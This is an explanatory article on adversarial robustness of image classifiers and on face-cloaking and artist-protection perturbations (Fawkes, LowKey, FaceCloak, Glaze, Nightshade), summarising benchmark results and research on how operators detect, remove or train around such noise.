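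RobustBench ranks networks by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly when an attacker may alter them within a fixed limit. Its standard test, AutoAttack, combines several attacks, including variants of projected gradient descent and the Square attack. A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if all of these attacks fail.

Testing a classifier with only one attack can overstate its robustness. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested ImageNet classifiers with both AutoAttack and a hundred steps of projected gradient descent. AutoAttack typically gave results two to six percentage points lower.

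The table shows leaderboard figures as of early 2026. The budget is an L∞ limit, so 8/255 lets every colour value in the picture change by up to 8 brightness levels.

| Collection and budget | Network | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Madry and others | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best | 93.68% | 73.71% |
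| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Best | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.52% | 0.00% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | ResNet-50, best adversarial training | 64.02% | 34.96% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best | 78.62% | 59.68% |

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues set the CIFAR-10 record in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), having added 300 million synthetic pictures to the training data. In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* still listed their network first. The best ImageNet network is a much larger and newer design than ResNet-50, so its high accuracy on unaltered photographs doesn't mean that a network can be made robust without losing accuracy.

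The best ImageNet figure may be higher than the one in RobustBench's table, which doesn't include a very large network trained on the web collection DataComp-1B. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) claims that this network beat the previous record by 11.4 points, which would mean about 71%.

*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* reports that accuracy under adversarial perturbations on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to 71% over six years, and that the best networks are often very large ones from industrial laboratories with big computing budgets. Few operators could train such networks for every category they moderate.

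The noise lowers the best CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 19.97 percentage points from 93.68%, so it succeeds against about 21% of the pictures that the network first classified correctly. For the best ImageNet network the figure is 24%. Both figures assume white-box access, so a protector working with a surrogate should usually expect a lower success rate.

### Outside the budget

RobustBench's budgets allow only faint noise, but a protector can use stronger noise. Visible speckle on a holiday photograph is far beyond 4/255. The operator can train with a larger budget, but as the ten-step results above show, robust accuracy falls steeply as the noise gets stronger.

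A protector can also choose a different kind of change. In a test in RobustBench's documentation, three adversarially trained networks correctly classified between 22.0% and 38.8% of pictures with heavy artificial fog, while an ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly. Fog is a bad case for adversarially trained networks, but the training helps on average over a wider range of distortions. One of the leading networks correctly classified 82.82% of distorted CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 73.46% for the ordinary one, although the leading network was also larger and had extra training data.

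Models look less robust when judged by their worst result across many kinds of noise. *Auto-ART* (2026), which combines a literature review with a testing tool, cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. In the worst case, the models did worse than random guessing.

### When the operator adds the noise

Adversarial training offers no proof that a cleverer search wouldn't find more damaging noise. Randomized smoothing does offer one, within a small distance of each picture. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out exactly how far the guarantee extends. The procedure has four steps:

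1. Make many copies of the picture and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy.
2. Classify all the copies with an ordinary network, preferably one trained on noisy pictures.
3. Return the most common answer.
4. If a share *p* of the copies gave that answer, and *p* is above 50%, certify the radius *R* = σ · Φ⁻¹(*p*).

However the protector computes a perturbation, it cannot change the majority answer if its L2 norm is below *R*. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 1.28, so *R* is about 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

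The proof compares two clouds of noisy copies. If a protector moves the picture by a distance δ, all its noisy copies move by δ, and the new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so the vote can't change abruptly. The vote falls most when the decision boundary is flat and at right angles to the movement. In that case, the share of copies with the original answer falls from *p* to Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − δ/σ). In the example, a shift of 0.3 reduces the vote from 90% to 75% at worst, and a shift of 0.64 reduces it to 50%.

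Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate the distance to the nearest error. For the smoothed classifier, it gives a distance within which the answer is guaranteed not to change.

A distance of 0.64 is very small for a photograph. A colour picture of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528 values. An L2 change of 0.64 spread evenly across them moves each value by 0.64/√150,528 = 0.0016, which is less than half a brightness level and too small for an ordinary image file to record. Moving every value by one level gives an L2 distance of about 1.5, and RobustBench's ImageNet budget of four levels allows about 6.1, nearly ten times the certified radius. The guarantee would therefore not cover noise as faint as the perturbation that made a classifier label the panda a gibbon.

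Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% on ImageNet for perturbations with an L2 size below 0.5. This means the smoothed classifier labelled about half the photographs correctly, with a proof that no such perturbation would change the label. At the time, no other certified method had worked on ImageNet.

The operator can enlarge the radius by increasing σ, but the network still has to recognise what is in the noisier copies. At σ = 0.5, the noise typically shifts each value by half the range from black to white. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes how combining smoothing with adversarial training increases the certified radii, and how other noise distributions can certify regions of a different shape.

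The operator also has to estimate *p* from a limited number of copies. If 900 out of 1,000 agree, the operator can be 99.9% sure only that *p* is at least about 0.867, which reduces the radius from 0.64 to 0.56. The estimate takes 1,000 classifications per picture, so a platform that receives a million pictures a day would need a billion classifications a day.

In smoothing, the operator adds the random noise, whereas in the earlier section the person trying to evade the classifier added it. Random noise is an inefficient way to fool a classifier, which now helps the operator. The operator can train a network to classify content correctly even under strong random noise, and that noise masks a faint computed perturbation.

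The certificate guarantees that noise inside the certified radius won't change the classifier's answer, even if that answer is wrong. If a smoothed classifier labels a marble statue as nudity with high confidence, noise inside that radius can't correct the mistake.

Certification is also possible for L∞ budgets, but it has lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures. RobustBench lists a small network with a provable accuracy of 32.24% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. That network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly, less than half the share an ordinary network does.

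### Cleaning the picture before classification

Operators can try to remove the perturbation while leaving the picture intact, much as text normalisation replaces look-alike letters with standard ones. This is called purification, and it doesn't require changing the classifier. Platforms already compress and resize most uploads to save storage, so some purification happens unintentionally.

Resizing can remove noise by averaging neighbouring pixels. Suppose the software halves a picture's width and height by averaging each square of four pixels. If the protector has brightened two of the four by 0.02 and darkened the other two by the same amount, the average doesn't change and the noise disappears. But if all four moved by 0.02 in the same direction, the average moves by 0.02 as well. A protector who expects resizing can therefore compute noise that shifts all the pixels in a larger patch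 together, though noise of a given strength will have less effect this way if the classifier's weights differ within a patch.

JPEG compression describes each small block of a picture as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, usually rounding the fine ones most heavily. If a fine pattern has a strength of 3 and the software rounds to multiples of 10, the strength becomes 0. Noise that raises the strength to 4 vanishes, because 4 also rounds to 0. But if the noise raises it to 7, the strength rounds to 10, so compression makes the noise stronger.

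Diffusion models offer a more powerful kind of purification. These image generators learn to turn random noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time. The operator adds enough Gaussian noise to the uploaded picture to mask the perturbation, then runs the model's denoising steps to recover a clean version for the classifier. Too little noise leaves some of the perturbation in place, while too much erases details, which the model replaces with invented ones. A face may come back slightly different, which is a serious problem for a face recogniser but a minor one for a nudity filter. Running a large model many times for each upload also takes far more computation than compression.

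### Detecting that someone has altered a picture

A detector only has to notice that a picture has been perturbed, without working out what the original looked like. The operator can then send the picture to a human reviewer, whom faint noise won't affect. For a protector, detection may be worse than failing to mislead the classifier, because it draws attention to the picture.

The operator can train a second classifier to tell altered pictures from unaltered ones. It can also use feature squeezing, which scores the picture as uploaded and again after smoothing it or reducing the number of colours. If a photograph scores 0.64 for nudity as uploaded and 0.92 after smoothing, the difference suggests that fine noise was holding the score down. A protector who knows about the check can look for noise that keeps both scores low, which is harder but may still be possible.

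The low base rate that makes floods effective also makes detectors less useful. If protectors have altered 100 of a million uploads, a detector with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% will flag about 111 ordinary photographs for every altered one it catches.

### Why so many countermeasures failed

Most countermeasures looked effective when first published. Researchers would add a processing step, attack the modified classifier with projected gradient descent and find that the attack no longer worked. Often the classifier was still vulnerable, and the attack had failed only because the processing step left it without a usable gradient.

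Suppose, for example, that an operator rounds every pixel's brightness to one of 16 levels before classification. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value unchanged, so the score doesn't move and the gradient is zero. Projected gradient descent then has no direction to follow. But a change large enough to push the pixel over a rounding boundary still affects the score, so damaging perturbations still exist.

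In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine countermeasures from a single conference, all claimed to withstand white-box access but without a proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients, which arose in three ways that closely match the methods of purification. A rounding step, as in JPEG compression, makes the gradient zero or wrong. Random resizing makes it different each time. A long chain of network evaluations, as in diffusion purification, can make it vanish or grow out of control.

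The protector can work around each problem. For rounding, they can run the real processing step when computing the score and use a smooth approximation of it when computing the gradient. For random changes, they can average the gradient over many draws. For long chains, they can look for a shorter calculation that gives nearly the same result.

According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), a countermeasure is probably hiding gradients if black-box methods mislead the classifier and white-box methods don't, because someone who knows more about a model shouldn't do worse. In one such case on RobustBench, a countermeasure's robust accuracy fell from 18.50% in the standard test to 7.40% in a more thorough test that restarted the Square attack, which uses no gradients, 30 times.

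Researchers then drew up a list of five such signs, and many began to treat a countermeasure without them as sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the list misses some cases of hidden gradients. They are particularly concerned about countermeasures that inject random noise into a network, because these often owe most of their apparent success to hidden gradients. Cohen and colleagues' smoothing also uses random noise, but its guarantee is proved mathematically and doesn't depend on any search failing.

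The stricter standard is an adaptive test, in which the tester studies the countermeasure and designs a method to defeat it. By 2020, most developers were attempting such tests on their own work. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) defeated thirteen recent countermeasures whose developers had attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy would have defeated all thirteen, and the researchers conclude that adaptive tests can't be automated. A high score from a standard tool such as AutoAttack is therefore only provisional evidence that a countermeasure works.

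*MeanSparse* (2024), a more recent example, adds an operation that suppresses small variations in the features of an adversarially trained network. It seemed to raise the CIFAR-10 record from 73.71% to 75.28% and the ImageNet record from 59.56% to 62.12%. RobustBench now lists 73.10% and 58.92%, slightly below the same networks' scores without the operation. The lower CIFAR-10 figure came from a test that approximated the operation when computing the gradient.

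Other claimed accuracies on the leaderboard fell further. One countermeasure's accuracy on perturbed pictures dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers also used noise computed against the network its developers had built it on. Four methods published in 2019 and 2020 correctly classify about nine out of ten unaltered pictures but at most 1.35% of perturbed ones.

Adversarial training has held up much better, but it can still hide gradients. *Auto-ART* cites a finding that this happens under some settings with TRADES, a popular version that balances separate losses for unaltered and perturbed pictures. Diffusion purification is harder to judge because RobustBench's rules exclude defences that use randomness or an optimisation loop.

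A countermeasure that fails an adaptive test may still work against a protector. The testers in these studies had the full model, plenty of time and expert knowledge, while someone who posts a photograph may not know that the platform rounds brightness values. But protectors usually compute their noise on a surrogate model, and hiding the gradient of the operator's model does not affect that calculation. A countermeasure that hides the gradient then helps the operator only if it also removes some of the noise.

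### When the surrogate doesn't match

RobustBench's figures are for a protector who knows the operator's model completely. Marchiori and colleagues tested adversarial training under more realistic conditions. They took the three tasks and 24 model configurations per task from Alecci and colleagues' study and trained each configuration in ten ways, which gave 240 models per task. One way was ordinary training. The other nine used altered pictures, and some of these nine used only random noise or simple changes such as blurring. The computed noise always came from surrogates with ordinary training.

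They measured the benefit as a relative reduction in the attack success rate:

(*A*₀ − *A*₁) / *A*₀

*A*₀ is the rate against a classifier with ordinary training, and *A*₁ is the rate after adversarial training. If the rate falls from 60% to 15%, the reduction is 75%. If it rises from 4% to 6%, the reduction is −50%, although only two more pictures in a hundred got through.

The most effective method computed new perturbations throughout training and gradually made them stronger. On the bicycle and motorbike task, it reduced the success of one group of strong attacks by 96.69%. But across all methods and tasks, 20.53% of the assessments were negative, with an average of −35.89%. A negative result means that the noise worked better after adversarial training than before.

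These results are less bad for the operator than they sound, because adversarial training tended to backfire against noise that already worked poorly. In 72.53% of the negative cases, the noise had originally succeeded no more than 20% of the time, so a small absolute increase in its success rate was a large percentage increase. Where the noise had originally succeeded more than 40% of the time, negative results were rare and averaged less than 6%.

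Marchiori and colleagues report that 28.70% of the cases in which adversarial training backfired involved a complete mismatch between surrogate and target, and only 1.61% a complete match. They call these numbers rates, but they are shares of all the failures, and the experiment was designed so that a quarter of the pairs differed in every respect while only about 4% matched in every respect. If the assessments were spread evenly over the pairs, adversarial training backfired in roughly 24% of the completely mismatched cases and 8% of the completely matched ones. This threefold difference is much smaller than the gap between the published shares.

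Their training was also milder than the training behind RobustBench's figures. Only 20% of the training pictures carried noise, and most methods computed it in advance. This may be why eight of the nine methods hardly changed the classifiers' performance on unaltered pictures. An operator who trains only on perturbed pictures could expect more protection but worse performance on unaltered ones.

The countermeasure can also weaken when the data changes. For classifiers that distinguish men from women, it helped much less when the surrogate's pictures came from a different search engine. Similarly, Serrano and colleagues found that adversarial training helped deepfake detectors on pictures from the familiar collection but could reduce their performance on another. This may matter more in practice than small differences in benchmark scores, because a moderation classifier faces new material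 every day.

Adversarially trained networks can also help the protector. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) compared 36 models and concluded that such networks make better surrogates because noise computed on them transfers more readily. This may be because a robust network relies less on the quirks that make noise specific to one model, so the perturbation has to change features that other networks use too. Protectors can download many of the networks on RobustBench to use as surrogates. Marchiori and colleagues, who used only ordinary surrogates, may therefore have underestimated what a well-prepared protector could do.

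### Is robustness worth the price?

The two ResNet-50 networks in the table allow a rough calculation. On unaltered photographs, the adversarially trained version is right 12.5 percentage points less often. On perturbed ones, it is right 34.96% of the time and the ordinary version never. If a share *q* of all uploads carried the worst possible noise within the budget, the two would make equally many mistakes when

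12.5 × (1 − *q*) = 34.96 × *q*

which gives *q* = 26%. Below that, an operator who counts every mistake equally does better with the ordinary network. The better CIFAR-10 results suggest a much lower break-even point for a simpler task, and an operator may consider one successful evasion much worse than one ordinary mistake. But if only a few users in a million alter their photographs, the case for adversarial training is weak.

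In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025) argue more broadly that many threats don't justify a robust model, either because an attack is unlikely or because the operator has a better countermeasure outside machine learning. They also identify cases where robustness is necessary. For a platform, such countermeasures include account checks and rate limits. These miss a single altered portrait, but one portrait is rarely a reason to retrain a classifier.

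## Do protective changes to photographs work?

A face cloak is a computed perturbation that people add to their portraits before posting them, so that a face recogniser can't match the face to their name. Free cloaking tools have been available since 2020. Some cloaks did very well in their developers' tests, but the operator of a recogniser can overcome them by training it on cloaked photographs or by waiting for a better one.

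### How a recogniser finds a name

A face recogniser first locates and crops the face in a photograph. A network called a feature extractor then turns the face into a list of numbers, its features, which should be similar for any two photographs of the same person. To identify someone, the recogniser compares a new photograph, the probe, with a gallery of photographs of people the operator can name. The probe might come from a street camera and the gallery from social media. The recogniser returns the names for the gallery photographs whose features are closest to the probe's.

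Suppose the features are just two numbers. Anna's ordinary photographs lie around (2, 3), and those of a man called Ben around (3, 5). A cloak moves every photograph Anna posts to around (8, 7), although she looks the same to her friends. A street camera's footage of her is uncloaked, so her features there are (2.1, 3.2). These are about 7.0 away from her gallery photographs and about 2.0 from Ben's, so the recogniser identifies her as Ben. But if a friend has posted one unaltered photograph of Anna, at (2.4, 2.8), the footage is only 0.5 away from it, and the recogniser identifies her correctly.

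### Fawkes and LowKey

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, presented the first widely used cloak. They assumed that the operator trains a model on the photographs it collects, so Fawkes is a form of poisoning. It works like this:

1. Choose another person, the target, whose features are very different from Anna's.
2. Pair each of Anna's photographs *x* with a photograph *x*ₜ of the target.
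3. Find the change δ that brings the features of the altered photograph as close as possible to the target's. In symbols, minimise Dist(Φ(*x*ₜ), Φ(*x* ⊕ δ)) while |δ| < ρ, where Φ is a feature extractor and ρ limits the visible change.
4. Post only the altered photographs.

A model trained on these photographs learns the wrong features for Anna. It still recognises her other cloaked photographs, so an operator who tests it on those will notice nothing wrong. But it fails to recognise her in unaltered pictures, such as those from a camera. The target doesn't have to be in the operator's database, because it is enough for the model to learn features far from Anna's real ones. Using a real person as the target also avoids extreme feature values that an operator could easily spot.

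Shan and colleagues reported that Fawkes prevented recognition more than 95% of the time, regardless of how the operator trained its model. They reported 100% protection against the services of Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. An additional false identity kept protection above 80% when half of the training photographs were unaltered.

Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, objected that these tests were too easy. The gallery in the commercial tests contained only 50 photographs, and the tests counted only the recogniser's first guess, whereas police often work from a list of candidates. They also pointed out that the best recognisers compare photographs using a ready-made feature extractor, as in the example with Anna and Ben, rather than training on each person.

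LowKey is a tool that alters gallery photographs. It moves each photograph's features as far as possible from their original values, with a penalty for visible change. It does this for four feature extractors at once, and for both the sharp photograph and a blurred copy, so that the noise survives blurring. The calculation also includes the cropping and alignment that a recogniser performs first.

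Cherepanova and colleagues tested both tools on photographs of 530 celebrities and cloaked the reference photographs of 100 of them. For Amazon's service, they added a million photographs of other people. The table shows how often each service identified those 100 celebrities from an unaltered photograph.

| Service and matches counted | Unaltered gallery | Gallery with Fawkes | Gallery with LowKey |
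|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, closest match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, 50 closest matches | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, closest match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

With Fawkes, Amazon's list of 50 candidates included the right person almost as often as without it. LowKey did far better, probably in part because it computes each cloak on four surrogate models. When the researchers used only one of the four, recognisers with a different architecture still found the right person among the 50 closest matches in up to half of the trials. With all four, the rate was at most 5.5% for every network tested. Those networks had all trained on the same collection of faces, but the commercial services presumably had not.

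These rates are now mainly of historical interest, since they describe the services as they were in 2020 and early 2021.

### The protector commits once

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argued in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that no cloak of this kind can give lasting protection. Their group included Florian Tramèr and Nicholas Carlini, whose adaptive tests had defeated many of the countermeasures in the previous section.

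Anna can't change the cloak on a posted photograph once an operator has copied it. The operator can then choose any recogniser, and switch whenever a better one appears. The cloak has to work against all of them for as long as her face remains recognisable, and a recogniser trained on photographs of someone at 20 can still identify them at 30. Evasion usually favours the protector instead, because the operator has to deploy a classifier first and the protector can then adapt to it.

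To test the argument, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used over 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each trial, they cloaked all of one celebrity's gallery photographs and measured how often a recogniser misidentified that person's unaltered photographs, then averaged the results over 20 celebrities. The cloaks worked against WebFace, an ordinary recogniser, with an error rate between 55% and 77%, compared with 8% for people without a cloak.

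Fawkes and LowKey have to be public for ordinary people to use them, so an operator can use them too. The researchers then ran photographs of half the celebrities through the tools and trained the recogniser to give the original and cloaked versions the same name. After that, people with cloaked photographs were no harder to recognise than anyone else. This is easier than adversarial training because the noise on a published photograph stays the same.

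A cloak might resist this kind of training if its noise depended on a secret random choice by each user, since one user's noise would then reveal little about another's. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe designing such a cloak as an open problem. The cloak would also not protect against an operator who waits for a better recogniser.

### What happens if the operator waits?

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the cloaks against recognisers whose developers had not prepared for them. The original version of Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially raised the error rate only for WebFace, the surrogate on which it computes its noise. An updated version from April 2021 raised the error rate to 100% on its new surrogate and worked on several older recognisers, but it failed against MagFace, which had come out a month earlier. LowKey worked against MagFace, but not against a recogniser that the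 researchers built from CLIP, a general image model that OpenAI released in the same month as LowKey.

The models that defeated the cloaks were about as old as the cloaks, so these experiments are better evidence of how quickly a cloak can fail than of what happens over many years. The CLIP result also involved a recogniser that nobody was known to use and that was slightly less accurate than the best ones.

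To test noise over a longer period, the researchers used ordinary object recognition, where many old models are available. They computed noise on four leading networks from around 2015 and tried it on later ones. The noise misled networks of the same period but had almost no effect on the most recent ones. This test involved evasion, unlike the face recognition test, but both depend on noise transferring to a model that didn't exist when the protector computed it.

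Switching to a better cloak doesn't restore protection that has already failed. When half of a person's photographs carried the old version of Fawkes and half the new one, the recogniser that the new version was designed to defeat was wrong only 6% of the time, because it could still identify the person from the photographs with the old cloak. A single unaltered photograph in the gallery also broke the protection, as it did for Anna in the example. An operator could therefore collect only photographs that people posted before the first cloaks came out.

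The operator doesn't have to give up accuracy either. Training a network to resist noise made it less accurate on unaltered photographs, as described in the previous section. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues avoided this by running MagFace first and using the more resistant recogniser only when MagFace gave a low-confidence result. Fewer than 2% of unaltered photographs needed the second recogniser, and the combined system was at least as accurate as MagFace alone.

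### Can the operator tell that a photograph has a cloak?

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a detector on cloaked and unaltered photographs of 25 people. When tested on photographs of 20 other people, it found 99.8% of the cloaked ones, and 99.8% of the photographs it flagged were cloaked. It did equally well on Fawkes and LowKey, although Shan and colleagues had reported that Fawkes withstood attempts to detect its cloaks.

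The second figure would be much lower in practice because few people use cloaks, as with the detectors in the previous section. If one photograph in a thousand has a cloak, only about a third of the flags would be right, assuming the test contained equal numbers of cloaked and unaltered photographs.

How much the detector's false alarms matter depends on what the operator does with flagged photographs. An operator who discards them loses very little by also discarding a few ordinary ones. This helps Anna if all her photographs are cloaked, because none of them remains in the gallery. If only some are cloaked, the operator keeps the uncloaked ones, which identify her best. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also warn that the police might take an interest in people who try to avoid recognition. A detector with so many false alarms would be a poor way to find such people, although someone with dozens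 of flagged photographs would still stand out.

### How strong is the objection?

The experiments favoured the operator in some ways, because only one person at a time used a cloak and the photographs came from a carefully prepared collection of celebrities. They favoured the protector in others, because the researchers counted only the recogniser's first guess and the noise didn't have to survive an unknown method of cropping.

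Regardless of these details, the argument requires only that operators keep the photographs and that recognisers keep improving in ways that weaken old noise. It doesn't establish how many operators will do this. A company that collects billions of faces may have no interest in the few people who use cloaks, but it benefits from a better recogniser without having to think about them.

The developers of Fawkes had already conceded part of this. Shan and colleagues wrote that the tool depends on people cloaking most of the pictures of themselves online, and that friends, employers and the press also post pictures. They advised users to remove their names from group photographs and to use privacy laws to get other pictures taken down. At the launch, their colleague Ben Zhao told UChicago CS, the news service of his University of Chicago department, that he expected short-term countermeasures.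 In the long run, though, he thought that "image-modification tools like Fawkes will continue to have a significant role". UChicago CS later quoted another member of the team, who described a more modest aim, to "give people some power that they didn't have before".

These statements do not answer the objection directly. In practice, the team responded to improving recognisers by updating Fawkes in April 2021, as a defender in an arms race normally would. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that no arms race is possible here, because an update protects only new photographs, which the operator does not need. Zhao's prediction could still hold for people who have few photographs online, such as children whose parents have never posted any, but even their cloaks would have to keep working against newer recognisers.

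The two sides also disagree about what people would do without a cloak. Cherepanova and colleagues offer LowKey to people who would otherwise have to choose between leaving social media and risking surveillance. An unreliable cloak leaves someone no worse off if they would have posted the photographs anyway. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues are concerned about people who would have kept their photographs private but post them because they trust the tool. A cloak that fails after a year leaves these people worse off than if they had never had one.

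### FaceCloak

Researchers have continued to develop cloaks. A recent one is FaceCloak, which Yahn, Ilhan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image*. Most tools compute new noise for every photograph, which takes a long time on an ordinary computer. FaceCloak computes a single mask for each person, which they can then add to any photograph of themselves:

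1. From one photograph, an image generator creates eight synthetic portraits of the same person with different expressions, lighting and poses.
2. The program searches a collection of faces for the one most similar to the person and the one least similar.
3. In ten steps of a method similar to projected gradient descent, it computes a mask that moves all eight portraits towards the least similar face and away from the most similar one.
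4. The person adds this mask to each photograph before posting it.

The mask usually changes each colour value by at most 8 of 255 levels. It may change values by up to 32 levels around the eyes, nose and mouth, and in finely detailed areas where noise is harder to see.

Yahn and colleagues tested FaceCloak on two collections of 500 people each, with more than 10,000 photographs of others in the gallery. They counted a photograph as protected if the closest match was somebody else. On average across six recognisers, FaceCloak protected 85% to 88% of the photographs in the first collection, depending on the surrogate, and about 81% in the second, which consisted of celebrities. The rates fell to 79% to 83% in the first collection and about 75% in the second when a photograph counted as protected only if none of the five closest matches was the right person. In the celebrity collection, FaceCloak's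 protection rate on the closest match was at least 13 percentage points higher than that of the best earlier masks of this kind.

These rates are not comparable with LowKey's, because in LowKey's test the gallery photographs were cloaked and the probe was not. In FaceCloak's test, the probe was masked and the gallery held unaltered photographs of the same person. An example would be an employer comparing a masked picture from an anonymous dating profile with the passport photograph it already has of an employee.

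A success rate of 85% for one photograph also gives less protection to a whole profile. If an operator looks up 20 photographs of one person, and each has an independent 85% chance of being protected, the chance that all 20 are is 0.85²⁰, or about 4%. The results are unlikely to be independent, because the photographs show the same face with the same mask. But an operator who knows that all 20 show one person can also look for a name that recurs in the results.

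Using the same mask on every photograph, as FaceCloak does, also makes the mask easier to remove. An operator who obtains one photograph both with and without the mask can subtract one version from the other to recover the mask, apart from small rounding and compression errors, and then subtract it from all the person's other photographs. Fawkes computes a different cloak for each photograph, partly to make the cloaks harder to remove.

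Yahn and colleagues did not test this, nor did they try FaceCloak on a commercial service or on a recogniser trained on masked photographs. Several of their ten recognisers, including ArcFace, were already in use when Radiya-Dixit and colleagues raised their objection. The results show that cloaks have become more convenient and transfer better between known recognisers, but not that a cloak can now withstand an operator who responds to it. Yahn and colleagues say that the tool is not a complete solution.

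### Does the noise survive ordinary processing?

Photographs change after people post them, even if nobody is trying to remove a cloak. A platform compresses them, a phone shrinks them to fit its screen, and someone may take a screenshot. Yahn and colleagues tested compression, blurring, added noise and changes in brightness or contrast, one at a time. They found that FaceCloak largely survived these changes, though the effect varied between recognisers.

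In *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?*, Sun, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested eight tools by compressing 100 protected portraits as JPEG files at a quality setting of 75 and then halving their width and height. The tools are meant to stop generative models from editing a portrait or making it appear to speak, not to defeat face recognisers, so the results are only indirect evidence about cloaks.

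The researchers compared a generative model's outputs from protected portraits with its outputs from the unprotected originals. Greater similarity means the noise had less effect. For DF-RAP, a tool designed to survive compression on social networks, structural similarity rose from 0.51 before processing to 0.88 afterwards. DF-RAP did better when the portraits were only compressed, but resizing them as well removed most of its effect. Four tools designed to protect against talking-portrait generation also became much less effective.

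Some tools lost less protection. For FaceLock, the similarity rose only from 0.52 to 0.60, so the edited portraits still differed considerably from those made without protection. For FaceShield, it was already 0.87 before processing, which left little room for it to rise. Sun and colleagues conclude that noise of this kind often does not survive common sequences of changes, which fits most of their results. But the amount that survives depends on the tool, and someone protecting a photograph can't infer it from tests of single changes.

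### Removing the noise with a written instruction

An operator can deliberately remove the noise. In *Fragile by Design*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested four tools meant to stop DreamBooth, a method for teaching an image generator to draw a particular person. The researchers applied two standard smoothing filters from a free software library to the protected photographs before training the generator. None of the tools then prevented it from learning the person's face. The protectors had white-box access in these tests, meaning full knowledge of the model, so a real protector would probably do no better.

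General-purpose image models make removal even easier. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, gave protected pictures to these models with a short instruction such as "Denoise the image". They did not train the models or adapt them to any particular tool. Across eight case studies, they tested six kinds of protection, including watermarks and noise meant to stop a model from imitating an artist.

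The case closest to face recognition was UnGANable, which protects portraits against one kind of deepfake. The deepfake software first has to reconstruct the face, and UnGANable's noise makes it reconstruct someone else's. Pleimling and colleagues kept only portraits for which this worked, so at first 0% of the reconstructions matched the right person. After the image model Stable Diffusion 3 had cleaned the portraits, 77.8% matched. Most of the cleaned portraits therefore still contained enough of the person's identity for a match, which someone running a face recogniser would also need.

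Simple smoothing already brought the rate to 63%, so UnGANable was weak even against old methods. Newer image models made a larger difference with Mist, a tool that protects an artist's style. After an image generator was trained on 19 protected Van Gogh paintings, a classifier placed Van Gogh among its three best matches for only 1.3% of the generated pictures. A method designed to remove such noise raised this to 48.2%, and a general image model called FLUX raised it to 74.6%. With so few paintings, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the differences are large.

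Pleimling and colleagues also tested whether a protector who knew about the method could defeat it. For two of the tools, they included the image model in the noise calculation to help the noise survive cleaning, but the model still removed it. They see more promise in noise made of coarse patterns, which image models are less likely to erase. A watermark of this type, VINE, survived cleaning in 88% of cases, but cropping away 0.7% of the picture destroyed it almost every time because too much of the pattern was at the edges.

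The experiments did not include Fawkes, LowKey or FaceCloak. LowKey's noise may be somewhat harder to remove because its calculation takes blurring into account, but blurring cleans a photograph much less effectively than image models do. Larger and more advanced models generally removed more noise in the experiments. An operator therefore has another reason to wait, since each new model can clean photographs that people posted years earlier.

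### Glaze and Nightshade

Glaze and Nightshade, also from the University of Chicago, are the best-known tools of this kind for artists. They target generative models rather than classifiers. Glaze alters a picture so that a model trained on it learns a style different from the artist's, and Nightshade poisons the training data so that a model learns to draw the wrong things.

Both face the commit-once problem. *LightShed* (2025) reports a program that detects Nightshade's noise in pictures 99.98% of the time and can then remove it. The program learns what the noise looks like from protected and unprotected versions of the same pictures, much like the detector for Fawkes and LowKey.

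The developers of Glaze and Nightshade present them as a deterrent that makes training on pictures without permission more expensive. By that standard, a tool can be useful even if someone can defeat it. A company that uses LightShed to find protected pictures and leaves them out of its training data has done what the artist wanted. But if the company can cheaply remove the protection and train on the pictures anyway, the deterrent is weak, and the results with general image models suggest that removing it no longer requires much skill.

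### How demanding were the tests?

In their survey, Zhang and colleagues distinguish three levels of testing for protective noise. At the lowest, the operator's system has not changed since the protector computed the noise. At the next, the picture goes through routine processing such as compression. At the highest, the operator knows about the protection and tries to defeat it by cleaning the picture or retraining the model. They write that claims of protection fail most often at this level.

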